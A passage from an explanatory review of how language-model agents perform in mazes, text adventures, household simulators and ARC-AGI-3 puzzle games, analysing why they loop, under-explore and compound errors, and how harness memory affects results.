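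The fogged grids of Arghal and colleagues would have suited such a test, but they did not measure success on them. The closest completed experiment is by Huang and colleagues, who wrote two descriptions of each of 100 floor plans. One lists every connection between the nine rooms, and the other lists none. Both name the room that holds the coin, and the rooms, the coin and the available actions are the same.

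With the connections listed, the models that wrote their own plans solved nearly every problem. Their success rate with hidden connections is not directly comparable because the rules for attempts differ. In the full version, a model has one attempt and must write the whole plan at once. In the hidden version, it can try again after a failure, and the total number of attempts allowed is one more than the number of hidden connections. A model could therefore make many wrong moves and still have a high success rate. Asking for one move at a time in both versions, with the same limit, would remove this difference. Huang and colleagues have already run simple programs on these floor plans, and their results can serve as a baseline. A model whose routes became about 1.75 times as long without the map would be doing as well as the program that always walks to the nearest unvisited room.

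## Do text games and household tasks show the same breakdown?

A robot in a maze chooses among four moves, while a player in a text adventure types commands such as "take lamp" and often has to work out which ones the game accepts. If 20 objects are within reach and the game accepts "put X on Y", that pattern alone allows 20 × 19, or 380, commands, nearly all of them pointless. The player also has to discover how the rooms connect, and an object from the first room may not become useful until a hundred moves later. Household simulators such as ALFWorld, where *ReAct* did well in 2022, have shorter tasks but similar demands.

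General knowledge helps more in text games and household tasks than in a maze, because a model can guess that milk is usually in the fridge but has no such clue about where walls are. But a model can also fail for more reasons, such as not finding the right wording for a command, or knowing the route but being unable to solve the puzzle at the end of it.

### Three collections of games

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024) tests language models on six games using the same setup. At each step, the model receives the rules, the possible actions and up to 16 past observations, and replies with one action. The games generate new layouts each time, so a model can't have memorised them. They range from BabyAI, a small grid with instructions such as "go to the blue ball", to NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master.

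Models from 2024 scored lower on harder games. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o scored 78% on BabyAI, just over 40% on the text game TextWorld, 34% on the puzzle game Baba Is AI and 33% on the survival game Crafter. On NetHack, the best model, o1-preview, scored 1.6%.

These percentages are on different scales. As the research group Epoch AI explains, a BabyAI task counts as solved or not, Crafter gives partial credit for milestones, and the NetHack score depends on the dungeon level and experience level reached. Some failures were also unrelated to layout. In NetHack, models often died from eating rotten food or ended the game by leaving the dungeon, although they identified the danger when Paglieri and colleagues asked them about it separately. The closest match to the maze results is a TextWorld task in which the player looks for a coin in a house. Models wandered, returned to rooms they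 had already searched and missed others.

At least one of these games has since become much easier for the leading models. In the summer of 2026, the company Quesma tested models on levels of Baba Is You, the commercial game that Baba Is AI is based on, and Claude Opus 5 solved them in every attempt. These levels differ from BALROG's, so the result isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 34%.

*TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combines 122 text games from five existing collections. Its prompt gives almost no guidance beyond telling the model to aim for the highest score, reply with a single short phrase and try "help" when stuck. Each game ends after 100 steps. The table gives average scores from Microsoft's results page, where o3, a 2025 model, ranks first. Walkthrough length is the number of steps in a known solution.

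| Collection | Games | Average walkthrough length | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld (cooking from a recipe) | 10 | 14 | 84 | 98 | 100 |
| TextWorldExpress (short generated games) | 16 | 33 | 81 | 70 | 92 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 12 | 6 | 57 | 28 | 88 |
| ScienceWorld (school science tasks) | 30 | 42 | 61 | 80 | 93 |
| Jericho (adventures written for people) | 54 | 87 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

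Scores don't consistently fall as the games get longer. The low scores on Jericho look like a breakdown with complexity, but all three models did worse on ALFWorld, which has by far the shortest solutions, than on ScienceWorld. One likely reason is that ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every failed command, whether the command was unrecognized or the action was impossible. Models often picked up the wrong object, then tried to take the right one as well, without ever inferring that they could carry only one. ALFWorld also gives no partial credit, which lowers its scores further.

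The 100-step limit makes Jericho look harder than it is. A player who follows the walkthrough can earn only 57% of the points in that many steps, so o3 got a little over a quarter of the points available within the limit. The walkthrough is also a demanding standard, like the oracle path in a maze.

Cui and colleagues designed one game without any navigation. The model receives a list of commands at the start and only has to repeat them in order, one per turn. Even some advanced models struggled with this, and a model's score on this game predicted its progress in the other games well (a correlation of 0.83). The correlation doesn't establish a cause, because better models tend to do better at everything. But a model that loses its place in a list of 100 commands will have trouble with any long game, however its map is laid out.

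The third collection, *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), gives models more time. It uses 25 text adventures that the company Infocom made in the 1980s. A single game can take a person more than 30 hours. The model has 500 steps and keeps the full history, including its earlier reasoning. It can also return to any earlier point in the game, so a fatal mistake sets it back only a few steps. The score is the share of essential puzzles and milestones completed.

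GPT-5 did best, with 38%. When Phan and colleagues added the official hint booklets to the prompt, GPT-5's score rose to 70% and Claude Opus 4.1's rose from 34% to 68%. The booklets contain graded, often cryptic hints rather than a list of moves, so the models still had to navigate on their own. The large gains suggest that much of these two models' difficulty was with the puzzles rather than navigation, though a hint can also reveal where to look.

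GPT-OSS-120B, which reached the exit in every one of Sandfuchs and colleagues' mazes, scored 12% without hints and 18% with them. Success in a maze of 19 by 21 cells is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do in a long adventure.

Phan and colleagues found errors that resemble those in mazes. As the history grew, models went in loops or acted as if they had picked up objects they had left behind. In the game *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions recorded in their prompt.

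None of the three collections can show that global structure causes the low scores. NetHack differs from BabyAI in its rules, length, scoring and number of possible actions, as well as its map. Only the ten TextWorld games in TALES form a graded series, from one room and one ingredient to 12 rooms and three ingredients. The solutions also grow from 7 moves to 44, so a drop in scores across the series would be hard to explain. There was no drop for o3, whose average of 100% means that it solved every level.

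### Harder deliveries in the same house

Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025), in *Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Table, Book on Shelf*, came closer to a controlled test. Their text game is set in a six-room home, and the model has up to 50 turns to deliver three objects. In the easy version, the objects are in plain view and near their common destination. In the hard version, they are inside closed containers and further from their destinations, which are all different. In some games, the player can carry only two objects at a time. The table gives the percentage of games in which the model delivered all three objects and then correctly declared itself done.

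| Model | Easy | Hard | Easy, two-object limit | Hard, two-object limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 81 | 81 | 81 | 94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 75 | 69 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 44 | 75 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50 | 38 | 56 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 75 | 13 | 63 | 6 |

Each entry covers only 16 games, so a difference of one or two games isn't meaningful. Combining the games with and without the limit, GPT-4o won 23 of 32 easy games and 13 of 32 hard ones, which is probably a real decline. Qwen's collapse is certainly real. The two best models each did about as well on the hard games as on the easy ones.

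The strong models held up partly because the easy games have their own difficulty. All three objects may belong on "the table", but the home also has a side table. Most models found the side table first, put everything there and declared the task done without looking in the remaining rooms. This mistake can spoil all three deliveries in an easy game but at most one or two in a hard game, which explains why Claude, without the carrying limit, delivered 75% of the objects in the easy games and 92% in the hard ones.

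The hard version changes containers, distances and destinations together, so the results can't show which change made the weaker models fail. Some failures were also due to format, because the harness aborts a game if the model leaves out the ">" sign before its command. Across all versions of the task, including some that also asked for a plan, the harness aborted 14% of o3-mini's games, mostly for this reason, while o3-mini failed to complete the deliveries in only 13%. On the hard deliveries, the harness aborted between half and three quarters of Qwen's games because of the format or the turn limit.

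The other common errors were more like those in mazes. All the models tried to walk straight into rooms that weren't connected to the one they were in, although the game lists the exits each time the player enters a room. The better models learned from the error message, but the weaker ones kept repeating the mistake. Models also invented objects or mistook a similar object for the one they needed, and often persisted in the error for the rest of the game. Jordan and colleagues are sure that people would find the game trivial, but they didn't test this.

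### When more text in the prompt makes things worse

Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025), in *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making*, found that language models can perform worse when the prompt includes more of the information a player accumulates over a long game. They tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, on an open 5×5 grid, an open 16×16 grid, and a 9×9 grid divided by a wall with a single gap. Every prompt describes the current state, and each row of the table adds something to the prompt in the row above. Each entry gives the percentage of 100 attempts that reached the goal, first for Llama and then for Qwen.

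| Prompt | 5×5, open | 16×16, open | 9×9, wall with gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and current state | 98 / 80 | 98 / 100 | 31 / 29 |
| + request to reason step by step | 98 / 92 | 94 / 97 | 36 / 35 |
| + results of earlier moves | 96 / 0 | 64 / 82 | 22 / 0 |
| + reward for each move | 93 / 63 | 63 / 89 | 18 / 0 |
| + total reward so far | 95 / 61 | 79 / 99 | 30 / 10 |
| + the model's summary of its own strategy | 33 / 88 | 0 / 69 | 0 / 20 |
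| Random moves | 44 | 11 | 6 |

The first row is the most useful for judging the effect of structure. Both models crossed the large open grid almost every time but usually failed on the smaller grid with a wall, so size alone was evidently not the obstacle. An agent trained by reinforcement learning always reached the goal on all three grids, so the task was possible within the 100 steps allowed, even with the wall. This is good evidence that such small models struggle with even one detour, though it comes from a single kind of wall.

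The evidence on feedback is less consistent. Llama did worse on the large grid when it saw the results of its earlier moves, and never reached the goal once the prompt included its own summary of its strategy. A poor summary can keep hurting performance because the model rereads it at every step. But Qwen's success rate on the smallest grid fell from 92% to 0% when the prompt included the results of earlier moves, then rose to 63% when it also included the rewards. If extra text had simply confused the model, adding more should not have helped, so a fault in the format of the prompt that produced the 0% result seems at least as likely.

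The study shows that feedback in the form of a log of moves and rewards can distract a small model that already has the current state. It doesn't show that planning everything in advance would work better, because even the basic prompt shows the model its new situation after each move. Recent leading models did better in mazes when they could see the result of their moves.

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks*, by Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2025), compared ways of making a model reason more between actions. The basic agent reads the manual and its full history. With "reflection", the model also comments on its play after each move. A "planner" simulates up to three moves ahead before choosing the next move. An "oracle" rewrites a list of general rules after each game and keeps the new list if the score improves. The four models had between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

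Smaller models gained the most, especially in the more complicated games. In one where the player delivers a message while avoiding an enemy, reflection with planning raised the median score of DeepSeek-R1-14B from 0.4 to the human level of 1. In simple games, the extra thinking could hurt performance. Llama3-8B got worse at choosing the better of two slot machines, which requires little more than counting wins. The largest model, Llama3.3-70B, usually moved two of the three disks to the goal in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle without reflection, but only one with it.

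Wong and colleagues conclude that the advanced methods are unstable, since results varied widely over three runs. They describe each score as an average over many games, yet all 48 scores for reflection with the oracle are whole numbers, which averages would almost never be. If these scores come from single games, the wide variation may be partly an artefact of not averaging. The study also compares four games without varying the structure of each, so it can't show how the value of extra thinking changes as an environment becomes more complex.

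### Long games that models have finished

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* mentioned that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed with a "vision-only harness". The game has a large world, many caves and buildings, and obstacles that the player can pass only after obtaining something elsewhere. This result is the most striking counterexample to the idea that models always break down as global structure increases.

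But the result is hard to compare with the maze studies. "Vision-only" means that the model sees only the screen, and doesn't cover what the harness stored between actions. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of actions or attempts. Phan and colleagues had warned in 2025 that earlier Pokémon runs by Claude and Gemini often relied on summaries of the history, notepads or pathfinding tools. A player who loses a battle can also continue from an earlier place, so finishing the game shows that a model can eventually get through, but not how many steps it wasted. The harness can matter a great deal even without such tools. On the puzzle benchmark that is the main subject of OpenAI's post, two settings tripled the same model's score.

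Familiarity might explain part of the success, as people have written about FireRed since 2004, but results on Zork, the best-known text adventure, suggest that this kind of knowledge helps less than one might expect. Cui and colleagues strongly suspect that several models had trained on complete playthroughs of Zork, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept mentioning the game by name in its reasoning. Even so, the best models earned less than half of the available score, and some kept trying to open a door after they had found another way in. A model may have read a walkthrough but be unable to recall the relevant part when it needs it.

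Newer models have also won games they can't have known. OpenAI cites GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training cutoff. The model played through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it wasn't controlled by a prompt alone. A card game also tests planning more than finding a way through connected rooms.

A text dungeon that one blogger wrote for his own tests is more relevant. It has ten rooms, three keys and a crank that rotates a room two rooms away, so the player has to turn the crank and then walk around to see what has changed. In June 2026, James reported in *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* that models up to Claude Opus 4.8 all failed, even though his harness kept a map and made the model write down and test hypotheses. The models tended to treat the crank as if it changed something in the room where they stood.

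*Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* (James, 2026) describes a run two months later in which the model escaped the same dungeon in 76 turns. A perfect player would need 48, so the model's route was about 1.6 times the shortest possible, even though it had to discover every mechanism. It solved the crank puzzle partly by luck, when it turned the crank to test a wrong idea about a lock and noticed on the way back that a passage had opened.

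This is a single run, and James had adjusted the harness the night before, so the new model may not be the only reason for the success. His June article had also explained the crank puzzle, though the model's wrong guesses make it unlikely that it had learned the answer. The harness did much of the record-keeping, which makes this a borderline case of prompt-only control, but the earlier models had failed with much the same help.

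Models still explore poorly in at least one demanding game. In July 2026, Epoch AI tested models on Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game in which the starting choice of cards can double the achievable score. The models could use 80% of their playthroughs purely for learning, but they tried only a small fraction of the 32 basic deck types, and newer models showed no clear tendency to try more. All of them performed far below an expert player.

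## Why do the errors occur?

A language model may repeatedly steer a robot into the same dead end for several reasons. Its occasional mistakes may add up, or it may have no record of its earlier visits. It may also head for the exit without checking the rest of the map, or fail to act on information it has. Researchers have found some evidence for each explanation, but each predicts errors in a different kind of environment.

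### Slips that add up

The multiplication used earlier for junctions applies to single steps too. If all $T$ steps of a task must be right and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $p^T$. At 99% accuracy per step, this gives 78% for 25 steps and 37% for 100. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the length $H$ at which the success rate falls to $s$:

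$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693. Because this small gain in accuracy lets a model complete tasks ten times as long, Sinha and colleagues warn against judging progress by short tests.

The formula suits one-shot planning, where a single illegal move spoils the answer. With next-action control, a robot in a maze can usually undo a mistake. Imagine a walker on a straight line who has to reach a cell 25 steps away and steps the right way with probability 0.9. It gains 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 cells per step on average, so it needs about

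$$\frac{25}{0.8} \approx 31$$

steps. The chance of making no mistake in 25 steps is only 7%, yet the walker arrives within 37 steps in 93% of attempts. That would count as a success even under the strict limit that Arghal and colleagues set, one and a half times the shortest route. A walker who is right 60% of the time still arrives, after 125 steps on average. The formula $p^T$ therefore matters in the loop mainly for mistakes that nobody can undo, such as a wrong push in Sokoban.

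A wrong turn adds more steps to a route when the dead end is deeper. Suppose a route has five forks, each with one right and one wrong branch, and the walker picks the right one 70% of the time. After a wrong turn, it walks to the end of the dead end, comes back and chooses again with the same odds. On average, it enters the wrong branch 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, times per fork. If the dead ends are two cells deep, this adds about 9 steps to the whole route. If they are ten cells deep, it adds about 43, even though the walker is no worse at choosing. Such mistakes can explain why routes get longer as mazes get more complicated. They can't easily explain a success rate of zero with a generous step limit, because this walker always reaches the goal eventually.

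### Models misled by their own errors

The formula also assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

Nearly all the instruction-tuned models tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, so a small constant error rate does not fully explain the mistakes.

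Accuracy could fall over many turns because the input grows longer or because it contains mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. They did worse as the history contained more wrong answers, even though the score counted only whether each new addition was right. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, so a history of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

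Larger models were just as susceptible, but the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern. The harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer to their old answers in their new reasoning. This fits the difference between generations in the maze studies, though it can't explain why the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B did so badly there.

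The effect also probably doesn't explain much of the looping that Sandfuchs and colleagues saw, because their prompt held only the last two maps and the last move, so the models had few past mistakes to imitate. The running total also exists only in the model's own answers, whereas a maze harness reports the robot's true position after every move.

To see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld and 33% in WebShop resemble it. But they looked for runs in which the model kept repeating earlier mistakes, and any kind of loop would match that description. The percentages therefore show that repetition is common, but they don't establish that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

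### A million steps without an error

Errors don't necessarily pile up over very long tasks, as Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed for at least one puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In the Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. GPT-4.1-mini, a small instruction-tuned model, made all of them correctly.

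Every prompt contained the strategy for solving the puzzle, so the model did not have to work it out. For an even number of disks, if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the next move takes that disk one peg along, going from the third peg back to the first. Otherwise, the next move is the only legal one that does not involve the smallest disk. Apart from the strategy, each prompt gave only the current arrangement and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting arrangement, and the harness passed both to the next call.

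The harness also asked for each move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability $p$ and all its wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of $k$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Suppose the model is wrong once in 1,000 moves, roughly the rate that Meyerson and colleagues measured for short replies. Without voting, it would make about 1,000 mistakes over the puzzle's million moves. If a move must lead by three votes before it is chosen, the chance of even one mistake falls to about 0.1%. The harness also discarded replies that broke the format or ran beyond 750 tokens, because the model was wrong about 10% of the time in replies that long.

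Voting works only if the mistakes are largely independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, found that voting helped very little in their addition task. One plausible reason is that all the votes there were based on the same history, including its mistakes, while each call in the Hanoi puzzle started afresh.

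The result shows that a prompted model can choose one action at a time for a million steps, and the error rate per move barely changed as the number of disks grew. But the rule makes every move a local decision, and the puzzle has no hidden information or dead ends. A model that can see only part of a maze has no such rule. If it picks the right way at a fork only 40% of the time, the same voting scheme would reduce that to 23%, because voting strengthens whichever answer the model already prefers. Voting would therefore not have helped the models that kept going up and right.

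### Going round in circles

In the small 6×6 maze, a robot without a map could repeat the same two moves until the step limit, and the argument is a general one. Let $x_t$ stand for the complete situation at step $t$, meaning the state of the environment and everything in the model's input. If neither the model's answers nor the environment's responses involve chance, $x_t$ fully determines $x_{t+1}$. So if a situation comes back after $k$ steps,

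$$x_{t+k} = x_t \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_{t+k+j} = x_{t+j} \ \text{ for every } j \ge 0$$

and the run repeats itself forever. A growing map postpones this, since each newly revealed cell creates a new situation. Once the robot stops revealing cells, the map no longer changes and the loop can close. Including the last two maps doesn't prevent it, because they recur as well.

The deeper the dead end, the longer a model takes to escape a loop by chance. Suppose the model steps towards the closed end 95% of the time and the other way 5% of the time. It then needs 20 steps on average to leave a dead end one cell deep. For two cells the average is 420, because after one step out the model usually turns back. For three cells it is about 8,000. Sandfuchs and colleagues stopped their runs at 400 steps, so under these assumptions many runs would end before the model escaped even a two-cell dead end.

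This is very different from the walker on the line. A model that moves the right way more than half the time recovers quickly from its mistakes, but one that moves the wrong way much more often than the right way gets stuck, and each extra cell multiplies the time it needs. Dead ends cause this second behavior because the right move there often leads away from the exit.

When the prompt includes the history, every input is new, so a loop is no longer inevitable. But the model may still loop by copying repeated moves from the history. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having Gemma 2 models choose between ten buttons with different rewards, after filling the history with repetitions of one button. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose that button up to 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The largest, with 27 billion, chose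 the most frequent button only 14% of the time. Copying is therefore a good explanation for loops in very small models, but probably not in larger ones.

### Trying too little

The button task is a version of the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses between options that give rewards at unknown rates. The player learns about an option only by trying it. Choosing the option that looks best so far earns a reward now (exploitation), while trying another may reveal a better one (exploration).

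*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on this problem. In the main version, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early on and never pressed it again in more than 60% of runs, even when it had 500 rounds. A few unlucky presses were enough to make it abandon the button. Other combinations of model and prompt had the opposite problem and kept pressing all the buttons about equally often.

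The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a summary of how often each button had produced a reward. The same prompt failed without the summary. The models tested are now old, but the experiment showed that a model may fail to explore even when the problem has no map and no dead ends.

Schmied and colleagues found the same weakness in somewhat newer models. In 50 rounds with ten buttons, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 tried only 6.5 of them on average, and it rarely tried a new one after the first ten rounds. When the harness made Gemma try every button once at the start, it performed almost as well as a good algorithm. The model could evidently use the information but didn't collect enough on its own.

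In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested exploration and exploitation separately. Reasoning models were the most promising at exploitation, but every model they studied did worse than a simple linear regression. Language models were useful for exploration when there were many options with meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest sensible ones to try.

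Two studies from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. In one task from *Failing to Explore*, the model looks for the highest point of an unknown landscape by asking about one point at a time. Models often settled on the first hill they found and used their remaining questions near its top, and they did worse than simple search programs. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon had five models choose experiments in a simulated laboratory with unreliable measurements. Three of them used most of their budget to retest candidates. They retested less when given a list of untried candidates, which suggests that they had retested partly because they could not come up with new ones.

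### Exploration errors on a map

Bandit tasks have no spatial layout, so these results apply only indirectly to mazes. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest link. In this study, a model explores a grid cell by cell and has to complete a goal task hidden there. It must first complete other hidden tasks, which have random names such as "B4KD" so that general knowledge doesn't help. At each step, the harness reports the model's position and the directions it can move, but doesn't provide a map.

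Park and colleagues wanted to count only the steps that no sensible strategy would include. They define a set of useful destinations, made up of unvisited cells next to visited ones and known tasks that are ready to complete. If the goal is ready, it is the only useful destination. A step that brings the model no closer to any of them is an error. This rule alone would miss a model that shuttles between two destinations forever, since each step brings it closer to one of them. So they also compute a score for the path since the last progress:

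$$S = c + e + n$$

Here $c$ is the number of separate loops in the path, $e$ counts every passage between the same two cells after the second, and $n$ counts every visit to the same cell after the second. When there are several useful destinations, a step that raises $S$ is an error too. A model that walks back and forth around a corridor cell makes its first error on its third visit to that cell. Visiting a dead end once and coming back does not raise $S$.

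An error counts as an exploration error if the model should have been looking for new cells, and as an exploitation error if it should have been completing a known task. If either would have been reasonable, the error counts as both. Across 13 models, from GPT-4.1 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, the rate of exploration errors (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 95% of the variation in success, while the rate of exploitation errors accounted for less than 1%.

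This is weaker evidence that poor exploration causes failure than it looks, because part of the relationship comes from the design of the task. A model can't complete the goal without finding it, and a model that gets stuck before then keeps making exploration errors until its steps run out, so the errors are partly a consequence of being stuck. The comparison is also between models, not maps, so it doesn't show that exploration errors are why more complicated maps are harder.

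Park and colleagues' experiments with changing the prompt give stronger evidence about cause. Adding a sentence that told GPT-4.1 to give priority to unvisited cells raised its success rate from 63% to 80%, while a sentence giving priority to known tasks lowered it to 50%. A program that listed the visited cells, the unvisited neighbours and the tasks ready to complete had a larger effect, raising Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 52% to 89% and GPT-4.1 from 63% to 93%, although the model could have worked out everything in the list from its history. Much of what looks like reluctance to explore may therefore be poor record-keeping.

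The weakness also doesn't appear in every model. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed the goal in every run. Gemini kept visiting new cells on its way to a known destination, while Claude tended to choose familiar ones even when both routes were the same length.

### Knowing without acting

Some models can work out the right action and still choose another. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to apply a well-known bandit algorithm, which gives each button the score

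$$\text{average reward so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}}$$

in one common form, where $t$ is the number of rounds and $n$ the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons that the player knows little about. For an untried button it is unlimited, so the algorithm tries everything once before repeating anything. Gemma identified the button with the highest score in 87% of cases. Yet even after a correct calculation, it more often pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (58%) than the one the calculation favoured (21%).

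*Represented but Not Used* looks for a similar gap inside the model. The researchers used two environments: WebShop, with at most 15 steps per purchase, and a 5×5 grid, where the harness lists the known cells and the model has 24 steps to reach the goal. They trained linear probes to predict from the model's activations how good each available action was. In the grid, an action was better if it left a shorter distance to the goal on the map known so far, with unknown cells counted as free. In WebShop, they rated a click on a product by the average reward over 40 trial continuations after it.

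The table shows the results for the grid, in percent. The last two columns give shares of all the moves that the researchers evaluated.

| Model | Mazes solved | Runs with a loop | Wrong moves | Wrong moves for which the probe found the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 81 | 58.6 | 58.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55 | 33 | 37.7 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 58 | 42 | 35.8 | 34.2 |

Almost every time a model chose a wrong move, the probe could read the right one from the model's activations. In the shop, it did so for 79–89% of the wrong choices. The models also often went back and forth in loops even though their input contained what they needed to stop, since the robot's known cells stayed in memory throughout.

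A successful probe doesn't prove that the model had evaluated the moves. The researchers trained the grid probe on 1,200 mazes with the correct answers, so the probe may have learned to combine simpler facts, such as the positions of the goal and the nearest walls. It did find the right move around known obstacles, where reducing the straight-line distance to the goal fails, but a grid of 25 cells has few complicated detours.

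The researchers therefore also tried to change the models' behaviour. They measured the typical difference in activations between good and bad options, then added it to favour the move the probe preferred. On 100 new mazes, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 14% to 30% and reduced the share of runs with a loop from 85% to 64%. The larger Qwen model improved from 59% to 68% and GPT-OSS-20B from 58% to 64%, but these gains are small enough that some may be due to luck. The controller also replaced moves into known walls with legal ones, which may have helped.

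These gains make it more plausible that the models contain useful information that doesn't affect their choices. However, the probe picked the best move about 98% of the time or more, so a robot that followed its picks should solve most of these small mazes. The steered models fell well short of that, so adding the difference evidently overcame only part of whatever makes the models choose badly.

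The result seems to contradict the blurred map that Arghal and colleagues found inside GPT-OSS-20B, one of the three models here. Grid size may explain the difference, since the researchers decoded the known map almost perfectly on a 5×5 grid, while Arghal and colleagues used larger grids. GPT-OSS-20B may have a good map of a small maze but fail to use it, and may lack a good map of a large one.

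### Matching the causes to the failures

Route length matters most when a mistake cannot be undone, or when an instruction-tuned model repeatedly takes its own errors as input. Length alone does not explain failures well when models choose one action at a time. The two small models that Yang and colleagues tested had far more trouble with a single wall than with a long open route.

Loops and short-sighted choices would likely produce that contrast. Both cause trouble when the robot has to move away from the goal for several steps, so failures should be more common in structured environments, especially those with deep dead ends. This explanation also fits the surprisingly good results on the Hard layout of Sandfuchs and colleagues, where several routes lead to the exit.

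If poor exploration causes errors, they should occur when part of the environment is hidden, since a model that can see the whole map has nothing to discover. In *Theory of Space*, having to explore for itself lowered GPT-5.2's performance far more than Gemini 3 Pro's, so the importance of this cause differs even between leading models.

The gap between what a model knows and how it acts is harder to link to complexity. It appeared in tiny grids and in a shop with no walls, and nobody has measured whether it widens as mazes gain branches. Running the same probes on mazes of equal size with more and more dead ends would test this. It would also show when the model's errors shift from ignoring an accurate map to relying on an inaccurate one.

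## How much depends on what the model remembers between actions?

None of these explanations fully separates the model from its harness. A robot may enter the same dead end twice because its model worked out the right plan but the harness then discarded that reasoning. Checking for this requires running the same model on the same task with different memory. The clearest results of this kind come from ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games that Lencevicius used to compare two harnesses.

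### Puzzle games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation launched the games in March 2026. According to its report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of at most five keys, click on a cell or undo the last action. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones, so a player who forgets what happened on level 2 will struggle on level 5. The foundation checked that a million random moves would not solve any level after the first, so luck is little help.

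The score compares the model with people who also had to discover the rules, which makes it fairer than a comparison with the oracle path. Ten members of the public tried each game. The baseline $h$ for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it. A model that finishes the level in $a$ actions scores

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline. An unfinished level scores 0, and the foundation stops the model after five times the human number of actions. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third.

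The foundation took the idea from SPL, a navigation measure that combines success with path efficiency, but it squares the ratio, which makes the score much stricter. A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level instead of 50%. Large differences in score can therefore come from smaller differences in the number of actions. A model that finished every level would score 13.3% if it took 2.7 times as many actions as people, and 38.3% if it took 1.6 times as many.

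The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of each game's ten testers finished it. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 0.5%.

### Starting again after every move

The foundation's harness used an almost minimal form of next-action control. A short prompt told the model that it was playing a game and should try to win, and that it should reply with an action. The prompt also included the line "your entire reply will be carried to the next turn". But a reasoning model does most of its reasoning in private text before the reply, and the harness discarded that text after each action. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July 2026, could see its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the reasoning behind them. According to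 OpenAI, it had to work out the game again before every action.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A single frame has 64 × 64, or 4,096, cells. If each cell takes at least one character, the number of frames that fit is at most

$$\frac{175{,}000}{4{,}096} \approx 42.7$$

One level of a public game takes about 50 actions. By the end, the model could no longer see the start of the level. It would also have lost its notes from earlier levels unless it had kept copying them into new replies.

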